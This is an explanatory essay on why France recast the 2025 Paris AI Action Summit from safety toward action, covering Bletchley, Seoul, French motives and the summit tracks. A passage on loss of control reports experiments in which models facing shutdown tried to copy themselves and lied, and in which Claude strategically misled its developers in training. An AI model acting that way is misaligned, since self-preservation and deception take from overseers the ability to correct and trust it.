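# Why the Paris AI Action Summit moved emphasis from safety to action

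## How the summit series went from Bletchley Park to Paris

The AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 with India as co-chair, was the third in a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea and Britain jointly held the second, the AI Seoul Summit, in May 2024. Government leaders and ministers took part in all three, along with AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Bletchley Park summit focused on AI safety, which in this series means work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, whether people misuse a system or lose control of it. In Paris, safety was part of one track out of five, and the organizers preferred to speak of "action", meaning concrete projects and wide use of AI rather than further pledges about risk.

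### Bletchley Park and the meaning of "safety"

The British government deliberately kept the first summit narrow. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the agenda was limited to the safety of foundation models (broad systems that people can adapt to many uses) at the research frontier. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made the case cautiously in a speech a week before the summit. Computer Weekly reported that he told people not to lose sleep over the most extreme risks and acknowledged that some experts thought they would never arise. But he argued that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if they did.

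On the opening day, 1 November, 28 countries, including France, the United States and China, agreed on a joint text with the European Union. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, centres on a single paragraph about frontier AI. It defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, along with some narrower systems that have comparably harmful capabilities. Because the definition depends on which models are most advanced at the time, a model that was at the frontier in 2023 may not be in 2025.

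The signatories saw two ways in which such models might do great damage. People might misuse them deliberately, and governments worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The models might also create "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a diplomatic phrase for loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Either could cause "serious, even catastrophic" harm, and the signatories thought the matter urgent because nobody fully understood what the models could do.

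Britain also presented its AI Safety Institute at the summit. It was the first such institute in the world, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), it was to examine risks from bias and misinformation to loss of control. The countries present backed a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher. A smaller group of governments and companies agreed that states should test new models before release. The testing agreement soon looked weak. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of four major developers had yet to give the British institute the early access they had promised.

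Participants talked about going much further. Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others suggested "gates", under which governments would presume a model dangerous, at least above some level of capability, until its developer had shown it to be safe. Participants also discussed testing models during training as well as afterwards. They left all this for later meetings. The chair's summary calls these "forthcoming AI Safety Summits by the Republic of Korea and France", so in November 2023 the British hosts expected Paris to be a safety summit too.

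### The complaint about present harms

The narrow focus drew objections before the summit opened. On 30 October more than 100 civil society organizations wrote to Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity", as Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) records. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, later used the same phrase about Paris, for nearly the opposite reason. The groups objected to the guest list because they thought a few large companies were shaping the rules while the workers and communities most affected were left out. They also objected to the subject. In the passage that UNI Global Union published, they complained of speculation about "remote 'existential risks'" when millions of people felt the harms of AI "in the here and now".

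Kamala Harris, then US vice president, voiced the second grievance most prominently, in a speech at the American embassy in London on the day the summit opened (White House, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She called AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons "profound" threats that demanded global action. But when an old man loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She argued that to define AI safety, governments had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". By that definition, a summit about bias or disinformation would also have been a safety summit.

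Academic critics made related points. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute said in Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2024) that the choice of topics meant that a large body of research on AI ethics and regulation was "effectively being ignored", although it already offered ways to deal with known harms. His colleague Sandra Wachter, who was at Bletchley Park, called the focus on existential risk "really problematic". According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, she also doubted the risk itself, pointing to the limits that energy and water supply place on it. Margaret Mitchell, chief AI ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said in early 2025 that the concern with existential risk had "drowned out" other concerns and that such talk gives policymakers little they can do now.

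The criticism fits the summit's program better than its documents. The declaration's signatories listed fairness, bias, privacy and accountability among the issues they called "critically important", but the only agenda they set was for "addressing frontier AI risk". It is harder to say whether attention to frontier risk crowds out attention to present harms. Harris called for action on present harms in the same speech that announced an American AI safety institute, which suggests that a government can attend to both. Participants at Bletchley Park also made that point, and some wanted current harms to be treated with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. Pressure to widen the agenda therefore existed from the first summit and came partly from its participants.

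### Seoul: a broader title and more exact promises

The second summit was smaller. Leaders met by video on 21 May 2024, and ministers met in Seoul the next day. The title no longer included the word "safety". TechInformed, a technology news site, speculated that the organizers wanted either to avoid a clash with an existing AI Summit in London or to cover a broader subject. *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) supports the second explanation. Yoon said he was hosting the meeting "to expand the scope of our discussion to include AI innovation and inclusivity". By inclusivity he meant that people should benefit from AI wherever they live and whatever they earn.

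*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) calls safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and says international discussions should cover all three. The leaders of ten countries, including France, and of the EU issued the declaration jointly.

None of this reduced the work on safety. On the first day, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, which are voluntary promises to identify, assess and manage severe risks. The signatories, listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

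Under the scheme, each company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless reduced, explains how it chose them, and says what measures will keep its models below them. It also specifies in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to publish all this in a safety framework by the coming summit in France.

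That promise is more definite than anything companies had made at Bletchley Park, but the companies set their own limits, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and no one can compel them to stop. Bengio welcomed the commitments and said that regulation would have to accompany them. More organizations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). CSIS reported in *France's AI Action Summit* (2025) that many signatories had met their commitments by the time of the Paris summit, but none of them presented its framework there.

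Governments made a similar commitment on the second day, when ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out when the risks of a frontier model become severe and to have proposals ready before the French summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) gives as their main examples a model that helps people acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The Bletchley signatories had covered loss of control in half a sentence, but it was now described in terms of behaviour that a laboratory could at least try to test for. China, a party to the Bletchley Declaration, sent representatives to Seoul but did not sign the ministers' agreement.

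The leaders' declaration came with a plan for an international network of AI safety institutes, whose members would share information about models and incidents. According to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the United States, Japan and Singapore already had institutes by then, and the British one had started with £100 million. CSIS reported in *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) that South Korea and Canada had announced that they would follow, and that the European Commission's AI Office was to do the same job for the EU.

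So the agenda had begun to widen before France held any sessions. CSIS saw "some merit" in the criticism that the new topics diluted what had made Bletchley Park distinctive. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI developer Cohere, welcomed the change. He said when the companies signed that Britain and the industry had moved since Bletchley Park toward "the most pressing concerns", including disinformation, data security and bias.

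The Seoul summit added two new aims to safety, but its most specific results were still about severe risk. France was already planning a broader agenda for Paris. IFOW's *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit* records that Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, outlined five tracks for Paris at the Seoul meeting, and French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that France had "deprioritized" misuse and loss of control in favor of its own vision of AI governance.

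### How France organized the Paris summit

The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) named France as the next in-person host on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley Park summit. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) therefore places France's offer too late, in the weeks after the Seoul summit of May 2024. At Bletchley, a spokesperson for the French presidency said France would be "happy to host" and spoke of the risks that certain frontier models could cause, but did not mention action. The new name was in official use by 21 May 2024, when the leaders at Seoul wrote that they looked forward to the "AI Action Summit". France therefore chose it at some point in the six months between the two meetings, well before the American election that changed the politics of AI.

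President Emmanuel Macron put Anne Bouverot, his special envoy for AI, in charge of preparing the Paris summit. She has a doctorate in AI and had run the GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators. When Macron's office called her in early 2024, she was finishing a report on French AI strategy as co-chair of the government's AI commission. On the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that July, she said France had "volunteered" to follow Britain. She also said the new name was meant to move away from a preoccupation with risk and show that governments were not just "meeting to meet". Five envoys worked under her, one for each track: public interest AI, innovation and culture, the future of work, global governance, and trust in AI.

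A steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions helped prepare the Paris summit, and from the summer of 2024 more than 800 people from government, business, research and civil society took part in working groups, according to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025). Partners around the world held about 100 events before the summit. India's role as co-chair became public in January 2025.

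The summit took place over two days at the Grand Palais. Companies, researchers, artists, campaigners and officials attended a forum on the first day, and heads of state and government met on the second. The hosts also organized an "AI Action Week" around the summit. It began on 6 February with a scientific conference, continued with a weekend of cultural events, and ended with a business day at Station F, a center for start-ups.

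More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended the Paris summit, including several dozen heads of state. The British chair counted about 150 representatives at Bletchley Park, while CSIS says the British capped attendance there at 100. CSIS judged that the larger attendance in Paris made it much harder to reach a consensus.

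## France's reasons for choosing "action", and the objections to them

The French organizers explained their choice of an "action" summit in interviews and official texts between July 2024 and February 2025. Most of the explanation comes from Anne Bouverot, who ran the preparations. It rests on four claims: the earlier summits had produced enough voluntary commitments, the word "safety" held people back, most of the world had no part in governing AI, and nobody had evidence of AI systems escaping human control. Critics answered all four claims, and some suspected that France had other reasons, more to do with its own AI industry.

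### Enough voluntary commitments

Bouverot credited the British and South Korean hosts with bringing people together and securing promises. But she said on the Washington AI Network podcast on 19 July 2024, two months after companies made the Seoul commitments, that "at some point you need to stop just doing incremental voluntary commitments". She wanted deliverables from Paris. France would seek no further pledges on testing AI models and would "take stock of what has been agreed". She repeated the message a week later in Axios' *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024).

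Tammy Haddad, the podcast's host, objected that no one checks whether voluntary commitments are kept. Bouverot agreed, and proposed setting technical standards and publishing the results so that outsiders could see who met them. She thought test results in general should be public, and pointed to the leaderboards on Hugging Face, which rank models openly. She made an exception for national security testing, which she expected each country to keep to itself. That exception is large, because it would probably cover tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, one of the main worries in Seoul.

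Markus Anderljung, director of policy and research at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, raised the same difficulty with TIME magazine shortly before the summit, saying that "commitments without follow-ups might just be empty words". Both he and Bouverot thought a promise worth little unless somebody verifies it. But Anderljung also wanted stronger ways of holding signatories to account and more companies to sign the Seoul commitments, especially in China, where only Zhipu had done so. Bouverot thought companies already had plenty of commitments. By February 2025 France aimed to make the existing ones compatible with each other and with regulation.

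Bouverot's argument is a good reason to hold a summit about results, but not a reason for those results to concern something other than safety. If the problem was unchecked promises, an obvious step for the hosts was to publicly examine the safety frameworks that companies had promised for the summit. CSIS reported that no company presented one there.

### "Safety" and the front foot

Haddad also asked whether this was why the name had changed. Bouverot replied that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so stops people from "being on the front foot". She doubted that frontier models or red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, meant much to citizens around the world. She would rather talk about what AI could do to detect cancers, change education or deal with climate change. In the summit's official press kit, she described the aim as a shift "from science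 fiction to reality".

She offered little evidence that talk of safety has this effect. *AI* (2024), the report of the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a government body she co-chaired, does cite surveys on public attitudes. In 2023, 68% of French, 74% of American and 79% of Chinese respondents thought that AI development should pause. Bouverot could take these figures as proof that the public needed reassurance, but they also suggest that the public cared more about the risks than she allowed.

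To Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, the downgrading of safety looked like a way of announcing that "we want to charge ahead, we're not going to over-regulate". Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, a group that campaigns against existential risks from AI, thought the hosts were turning a safety summit into "a French industry fair".

Bouverot's statements largely confirm Miotti's description. On 5 February 2025 she told the foreign affairs committee of the French parliament that the summit had a clear economic objective, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025)). In an article that month, *Bending AI development towards shared progress*, Bouverot (2025) called the summit "a unique opportunity for France to showcase its innovation ecosystem" and to announce new investments. The press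 kit has pages on French start-ups, tax credits and nuclear power, including details of the five- to fifteen-year electricity contracts open to large users such as data centers. Bouverot also listed societal and diplomatic objectives, so "industry fair" leaves out a lot, but promotion was a stated purpose of the event.

Russell's charge is harder to judge. In her article, Bouverot warned Europe against impeding AI "through excessive caution" and asked it to simplify its regulations. Yet in March 2024 her commission had recommended that France use the summit to set up a World AI Organization, which would draw up binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. People who simply dislike rules would not propose such a body. By early 2025 the proposal was gone. The press kit said that "one single governance initiative is not the answer" and favored coordinating existing bodies. French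 ambitions for international rules seem to have shrunk in less than a year, which makes Russell's reading more convincing for February 2025 than for the time when France chose the name.

### Seven countries in, 119 out

The organizers argued that many countries were excluded from international work on AI. According to the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit press kit, only seven countries, including France, took part in all the main international initiatives on AI, and 119 took part in none. On the podcast, Bouverot said she did not want a conversation "for the happy few". She said that wherever she went she heard a "very loud and clear message" that countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia wanted to take part in AI and needed computing power, data and practical training to do so.

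For this reason, in July 2024 she already regarded public interest AI as the main deliverable. The term means AI built from shared resources, such as open data and tools, for social purposes and for countries without large AI industries. The plan later became a foundation, which France launched at the summit.

This was probably the most attractive part of the French case. *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, points out that many countries worry above all about missing the opportunities of AI and find openness and innovation a more inspiring message than future risks. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, also supported the aim. He said that the French organizers cared a lot about AI's effect on the global majority and that he embraced this mission "completely", but he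 denied that it had to come at the expense of work on extreme risks. To combine the two, Anderljung suggested that governments that receive help in sharing the benefits of AI could commit in return to good safety practice.

Bengio seems right about the logic. The count shows that too few governments have a say, which is a reason to invite more of them, but not a reason for them to hear less about severe risks. A country with no AI companies of its own has, if anything, fewer means of protecting itself against other people's models. In practice, inviting more governments and discussing severe risks do compete a little for time, and the Paris sessions ran in parallel, so nobody could attend them all. If a hundred delegations arrive wanting computing power and data, the host has to give time to that, but France could still decide how much time to leave for safety.

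### "No evidence" of loss of control

Loss of control was not on the Paris agenda. Bouverot told TIME in February 2025 that there was "no evidence of that risk today". She thought the Bletchley Park summit had taken place in "a bit of a science fiction moment", when ChatGPT was new and had captured people's imaginations.

Her commission had been more guarded a year earlier. Its members wrote that AI could not yet surpass human intelligence in all tasks, let alone threaten humanity, and might never do either. But they thought these possibilities called for vigilance, and that France needed to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to anticipate new risks.

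Meanwhile, evidence for the safety concerns had grown. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, tested leading models in a fictional scenario in which they faced being shut down. Some, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, tried and failed to copy themselves to another server. When the researchers asked why, the models sometimes lied. That month, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research also reported that a version of Claude had strategically misled its developers during training. Russell told TIME that the things people had been writing about for ten years were now happening. Bengio saw strong and simple evidence that developers were building systems with goals of their own, including "emergent self-preservation goals".

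Researchers had staged these situations, so Bouverot was right if she meant that no system had actually escaped human control, but wrong if she meant that nobody had grounds to expect it, because the experiments had provided such grounds two months earlier. She and Bengio also disagreed about what governments should do while scientists remain divided. Bouverot wanted to work "from the level of scientific consensus, whatever level of consensus is reached". Bengio appealed to the precautionary principle, under which governments take preventive measures before scientists agree because the potential harm is so severe. France had come close to Bengio's position in 2023, when it signed the Bletchley Declaration, which treated scientific uncertainty as a reason for urgency.

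### The commission report and the fear of American dominance

Other explanations start from French interests. Pouget traced the French position to the commission's report, which in his view "largely dismisses the risks as hype" and suggests that talk of risk serves to justify barriers to entry that benefit the dominant companies, most of them American. Bouverot co-chaired the commission with the economist Philippe Aghion, and according to SCAI's *Report proposed by the government's AI commission*, they submitted the report to President Macron on 13 March 2024, about two months before the name "AI Action Summit" was in official use.

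The text is more careful than Pouget's summary of it. The relevant chapter is titled "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it", and the commission answers the question of whether we should be afraid with "No, but as with any tool, we must be vigilant." Its members rejected "horror scenarios" and said that hypothetical threats to humanity could not be the "alpha and omega" of policy. Citing a RAND study, they judged that generative AI made biological weapons no easier to produce than an online search did. Yet they put "critical emergent behavior" on their list of systemic risks and wanted the state to test advanced models.

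The commission plainly feared American dominance. It found that one American company held 80% of the market in designing graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and that three held two-thirds of the data center market. Its main explanation was that the large technology companies had grown during the digital revolution until they discouraged new competitors, and that they dominated AI from the start because they already controlled much of the data and computing power. This explanation had little to do with talk about safety.

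The commission addressed risk in its discussion of open models, whose code and parameters anyone can download and modify. Some people want to restrict or register these models to limit misuse. The commission conceded that open models make disinformation cheaper to produce and help people create sexual images without consent, but argued that existing models, already widely available online, could do both. It concluded that open models pose no significant additional risk compared with closed ones and that they let new companies into the market. If so, restrictions would protect incumbents without making anyone much safer. This is a serious argument, but it relied on what was known about the models of the time, and its conclusion may not hold for much more capable ones.

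Pouget reports that the commission saw a rule in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, about foreigners who train powerful models on American computers, as an attempt to slow foreign AI development and reinforce American domination. The English edition's box on the order is milder in tone. It describes the duties of computing providers and adds that the number of operations is a poor measure of what a model can do.

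The report appeared eleven months before the Paris summit, early enough to serve as an explanation of it. The commission worked from September 2023 to February 2024, a period that included the Bletchley Park summit. In its view, "discourses based on existential risks" had prevailed there, while France had also stressed benefits. It suggested that a French summit could give developing countries access to computing power, fund shared data, study the future of work, bring safety standards closer together and set up a system of world governance. Most of the Paris program resembles these proposals.

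### Mistral and the EU AI Act

People also often point to Mistral AI, the Paris company that builds some of Europe's most capable models, to explain France's choice. While the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in trying to loosen the rules. According to Neuillé, the argument was that the Act could kill Mistral and other promising European companies, and France pressed for changes until the last minute before voting in favor. Mistral lobbied for softer rules too. Pouget goes further, saying that France "almost sank" the Act over its new restrictions on powerful AI systems.

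The dates also fit this explanation. In March 2024, when the Act was still awaiting adoption, the commission could already describe France's position in the negotiations as a search for balance between protection and innovation. The government had therefore resisted strict rules for powerful models before it renamed the summit, and the two decisions are probably related.

Even so, the case is circumstantial. Neither Neuillé nor Pouget offers evidence that Mistral's interests decided the summit's focus. Pouget treats the idea as a suspicion that France would have to dispel by convincing others it was not simply protecting its would-be champions. He also notes that Macron had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018, years before Mistral existed. The company gave France a stronger reason for a view it already held. Mistral had also signed the Seoul commitments, so it did not object to all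 promises about severe risk, at least not to voluntary ones.

### Investment, Trump and DeepSeek

Macron announced about €109 billion of investment in French data centers and AI projects at the time of the summit and declared France "back in the AI race", Computer Weekly reported. This was private money, according to a later record of the Assemblée nationale. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced another €200 billion for the EU. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) reports that €50 billion of that was public money and that companies were to provide the other €150 billion over five years.

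These sums came too late to explain a name chosen by May 2024, but France already wanted investment by then. The commission had calculated that the United States put 20 times as much money into AI as France did, and it recommended making France a major center of computing power. Attracting capital was part of the summit plan by July 2024, almost seven months before Macron announced a figure. That month, Bouverot talked on the Washington AI Network podcast about Choose France, the yearly event at Versailles to which the government invites companies that invest in the country. She said other governments were already asking whether the summit would do something similar for them.

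On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which had required developers to share safety test results for certain AI systems with the US government. Trump then announced Stargate, a data center project of about $500 billion by Oracle, OpenAI and SoftBank. The following week, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek presented a model that supposedly performed as well as American ones at much lower cost. On 11 February JD Vance, the new US vice president, told the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He wanted the focus on opportunity, though he did not propose dropping every safety concern. Macron said Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world" and would simplify its rules. Von der Leyen promised to cut red tape.

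DFRLab's Mark Scott, writing on the day of Vance's speech, linked the move from safety to competition to the new leaders in Washington and Brussels. The change of leaders explains well what delegates heard in Paris, but it cannot explain the French decision, which came before the American election. When Bouverot explained the new name on the podcast in July 2024, she remarked that nobody knew how the election would turn out. Pouget's commentary on the new French priorities appeared five days later.

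At the parliamentary hearing on 5 February, a deputy noted that the word "efficient" appeared in the title of a session on AI governance, soon after Trump had created a department of efficiency under Elon Musk. Bouverot answered that the organizers had chosen the titles well before the previous two weeks, and not for political reasons. Her answer alone does not rule out that Trump's election in November 2024 influenced the titles, but it could not have influenced the summit's name or main deliverable, which she had already discussed in July.

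DeepSeek's timing also rules it out as a reason for choosing "action". Bouverot told the deputies that its success showed how open source offers new companies a cheaper and more agile route, and she described a French and European "third way" of smaller open models for particular uses. Her commission had already argued for open models in March 2024, so DeepSeek gave her a new, if imperfect, example. Julien Nocetti, an adviser at the French foreign ministry speaking for himself, told the same hearing that DeepSeek was not purely open source, because the company had not published all its data.

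## The five tracks and the place they left for safety

The working groups under the five envoys were supposed to have results ready by February 2025, but their results were very uneven. The public interest AI track produced a foundation and $400 million in pledges. In the trust in AI track, which included safety, France asked companies for no new commitments.

### Public interest AI and its foundation

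Martin Tisné, the envoy for public interest AI, heads the AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. The Artificial Intelligence Action Summit press kit lists three problems for the track. Inequality was growing between the people who control AI and those who only use it. A few private companies made most of the progress, which left many countries with no leverage over a critical technology. Researchers were missing chances to fight diseases such as cancer because data were scarce and public interest projects were scattered.

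Tisné proposed a platform for data, open models and other tools that any state or organization could reuse. It became Current AI, a grant-making foundation that France and its partners launched on 11 February 2025. According to Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, Tisné saw data rather than computing power as the bottleneck. Governments hold much of the data that would help medical research, for example, but outsiders cannot easily use it. Bouverot's diagnosis was broader, because she had also heard requests for computing power. In his statement at the launch, Macron promised both data and computing power.

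France provided €100 million of the $400 million, about a quarter, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* (July 2026), though some accounts give the impression that it provided the full amount. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists the core partners as the French government, the AI Collaborative, Google, Salesforce, and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, but does not give their individual contributions. The governments of Chile, Finland, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland also promised support, though not necessarily money. India appears among the founding members in the summit's final declaration but not on the foundation's own list.

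Current AI has spent little so far. It made its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after the launch, totaling $3.2 million, less than 1% of the pledges. The money went to four organizations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. Their projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous data in the Amazon, and tools for auditing AI systems. The foundation and the Indian government's language unit also developed Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. In July 2026, Current AI launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organizations built in seven weeks.

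Ayah Bdeir, Current AI's chief executive, told TechCrunch that "scale is not always the measure" when asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference. That is a reasonable defense of the individual projects, but Current AI has barely begun to meet its founders' goals of raising $2.5 billion over five years and offering an alternative to the largest companies.

The foundation does some work on safety, but in a different sense from the one used at Bletchley Park. Tisné told Kahn that small models built for particular uses are easier to deploy safely, because developers can more easily make sure they don't amplify biases. Grants for auditing serve a similar purpose. This work is closer to what Kamala Harris asked for in 2023 than to preventing severe harm from frontier AI.

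### Culture, energy and work

Roxanne Varza, the director of Station F, was the envoy for innovation and culture. Her track aimed mainly to get companies and public services to adopt AI faster, and to make sure that AI developers respected copyright and artists were paid for their work. The organizers also planned a project to bring AI to more languages, countries and sectors and to make it easier for small firms to use. Current AI made languages its first priority. Copyright received less attention in the final declaration, where intellectual property is one item in a long list of questions for "global reflection".

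The environment was one of the summit's three official aims but had no track of its own, so the organizers described the work on it under the innovation and culture track. They cited a forecast that the AI sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023, and called the trend unsustainable. More than 150 organizations in 20 countries contributed to the response. Its main result was the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, led by France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union. techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* reports that the coalition has 91 members, including 37 technology companies and ten countries. The members want international discussions to treat sustainability as seriously as security and ethics.

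The International Energy Agency added an observatory on energy, AI and data centers. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* reported that the agency's head, Fatih Birol, said it would open on 10 April 2025, which it did. These announcements came in the same week that Macron announced the investments in data centers. The organizers saw no contradiction, because 93% of the electricity France produced in 2023 was low-carbon, most of it nuclear. That answers the objection about emissions, at least for data centers in France, but not the one about how much energy AI uses.

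Sana de Courcelles, the envoy for the future of work, relied on "social dialogue", meaning regular talks between employers, unions and governments. Almost 40 representatives took part in her group. They wanted to connect public and private bodies in a network of observatories to measure how AI affects jobs and what happens when software manages workers. In the final declaration, governments only "recognize the need" for such knowledge and mention the network as a way to get it, without setting a budget or date.

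The summit also offered companies a Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work, on training, workers' privacy and digital skills. It covers the people who label and clean the data used to train AI, whom most discussions of AI and jobs leave out. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit on the summit's steering committee, welcomed the pledge, but it was not neutral because its own guidelines had informed the text.

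### Coordination instead of a new institution

Henri Verdier, the envoy for global governance, had to deal with many overlapping initiatives. The G7 had its Hiroshima process, Britain had started the safety summits, and in February 2024 companies had signed their own accord against deceptive AI in elections. The organizers observed that this left companies with very strict demands on paper but very loose ones in practice, because no competent institution checked what they did. Small firms suffered most from the differences between national rules.

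Verdier's group had 70 partners, and India co-chaired it. The organizers wanted to coordinate the existing bodies, beginning with the Global Partnership on AI, whose members were to meet in Paris the day before the summit and agree on a plan for 2025. This does not quite address the problem as diagnosed, because if nobody has the power to check on companies, better coordination among the existing bodies will not give it to them.

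Governments in Paris backed two United Nations projects, an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. They had already agreed to both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the summit helped keep them moving before the UN General Assembly set them up in August 2025. After the summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering a request to end the summits and concentrate on bodies like these. The series still continued with a meeting in India in February 2026.

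France also continued to bring companies into meetings of governments. When it hosted the G7 in Évian in June 2026, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI joined the leaders for a working lunch on regulation and infrastructure. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* treats this as a continuation of France's approach in Paris.

### Trust in AI, the track that included safety

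Guillaume Poupard, the envoy for trust in AI, had run France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, from 2014 to 2022, and much of the track's program came from his field. The program still covered misuse of AI, but not loss of control. The organizers promised results on AI and cybersecurity, serious risks from malicious use, and disinformation, and they planned discussions of ethics and discrimination. For 11 February they scheduled an exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and security experts would work through simulated cyber crises involving AI systems.

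Before the summit, GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* counted safety as a core component of the event but warned that the broader scope could dilute it. The press kit supports both points. Its section on trust calls safety and security "central to trust" and treats trust as a prerequisite for the "overarching aim" of public interest AI. Safety had been the purpose of the Bletchley Park meeting, but by Paris it had become a condition for the wide use of AI.

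The organizers summed up their approach as "science, solutions and standards", three kinds of public goods that every country should be able to use. Science meant a shared understanding of the risks, which they said the Bletchley Park summit had started. Solutions were open technical tools for making AI safer. Standards were common rules that would keep national systems from diverging and lead them toward "high levels of safety and security".

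The science was the strongest part. On 29 January 2025 Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues published the first full International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned after the Bletchley Park summit. 96 experts contributed, according to techUK, and 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. The experts examined what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how developers can reduce them. They reported broad agreement that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control, but strong disagreement about the next several years, with some experts considering it implausible and others likely.

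Bouverot had said she wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed. The report offered her some support, since the experts saw no danger from the systems of the time, but it did not justify dropping the subject. The experts deliberately made no policy recommendations, so governments would have had to decide for themselves how to respond, and they had little opportunity to do that in Paris. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the London defense and security think tank RUSI, describes the report's scientists as "sidelined" in a hall hung with banners that promoted science over science fiction. Bengio presented the findings mostly at side events. A second edition of the report followed in February 2026, in time for the summit in India.

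One example of the solutions presented was ROOST, a group launched at the summit with support from OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. It develops free tools that help online platforms detect child sexual abuse material. This work is valuable and addresses a present harm, but it has little to do with the severe risks that companies had promised in Seoul to manage.

The organizers' only plan for the Seoul commitments was the stock-taking that Bouverot had announced. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, one of the original aims of the series was to give companies a venue to present and improve their safety frameworks. But the French hosts left this out of the program, and companies used the stage to present new products.

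A civil society group assessed compliance instead. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker, cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), listed six companies as having fully met the commitments by 10 February 2025, four as having partly met them, and six as having fallen short. CSIS wrote that "many" had complied, which is true only if partial compliance counts. The tracker's total of 16 matches the number of original signatories. Others joined later, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the total at 20.

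Ten of 16 companies had not fully delivered on their pledges, which is a reason to doubt the French decision not to follow up. France could have asked them why without seeking a new pledge.

On 31 January 2025 the French government announced INESIA, a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. Its tasks are to analyze systemic risks to national security, support the enforcement of AI rules, and test models' performance and reliability. It connects four existing bodies, including ANSSI and the computer science institute Inria, without creating a new legal entity. The prime minister's defense and security secretariat and the economy ministry jointly direct it.

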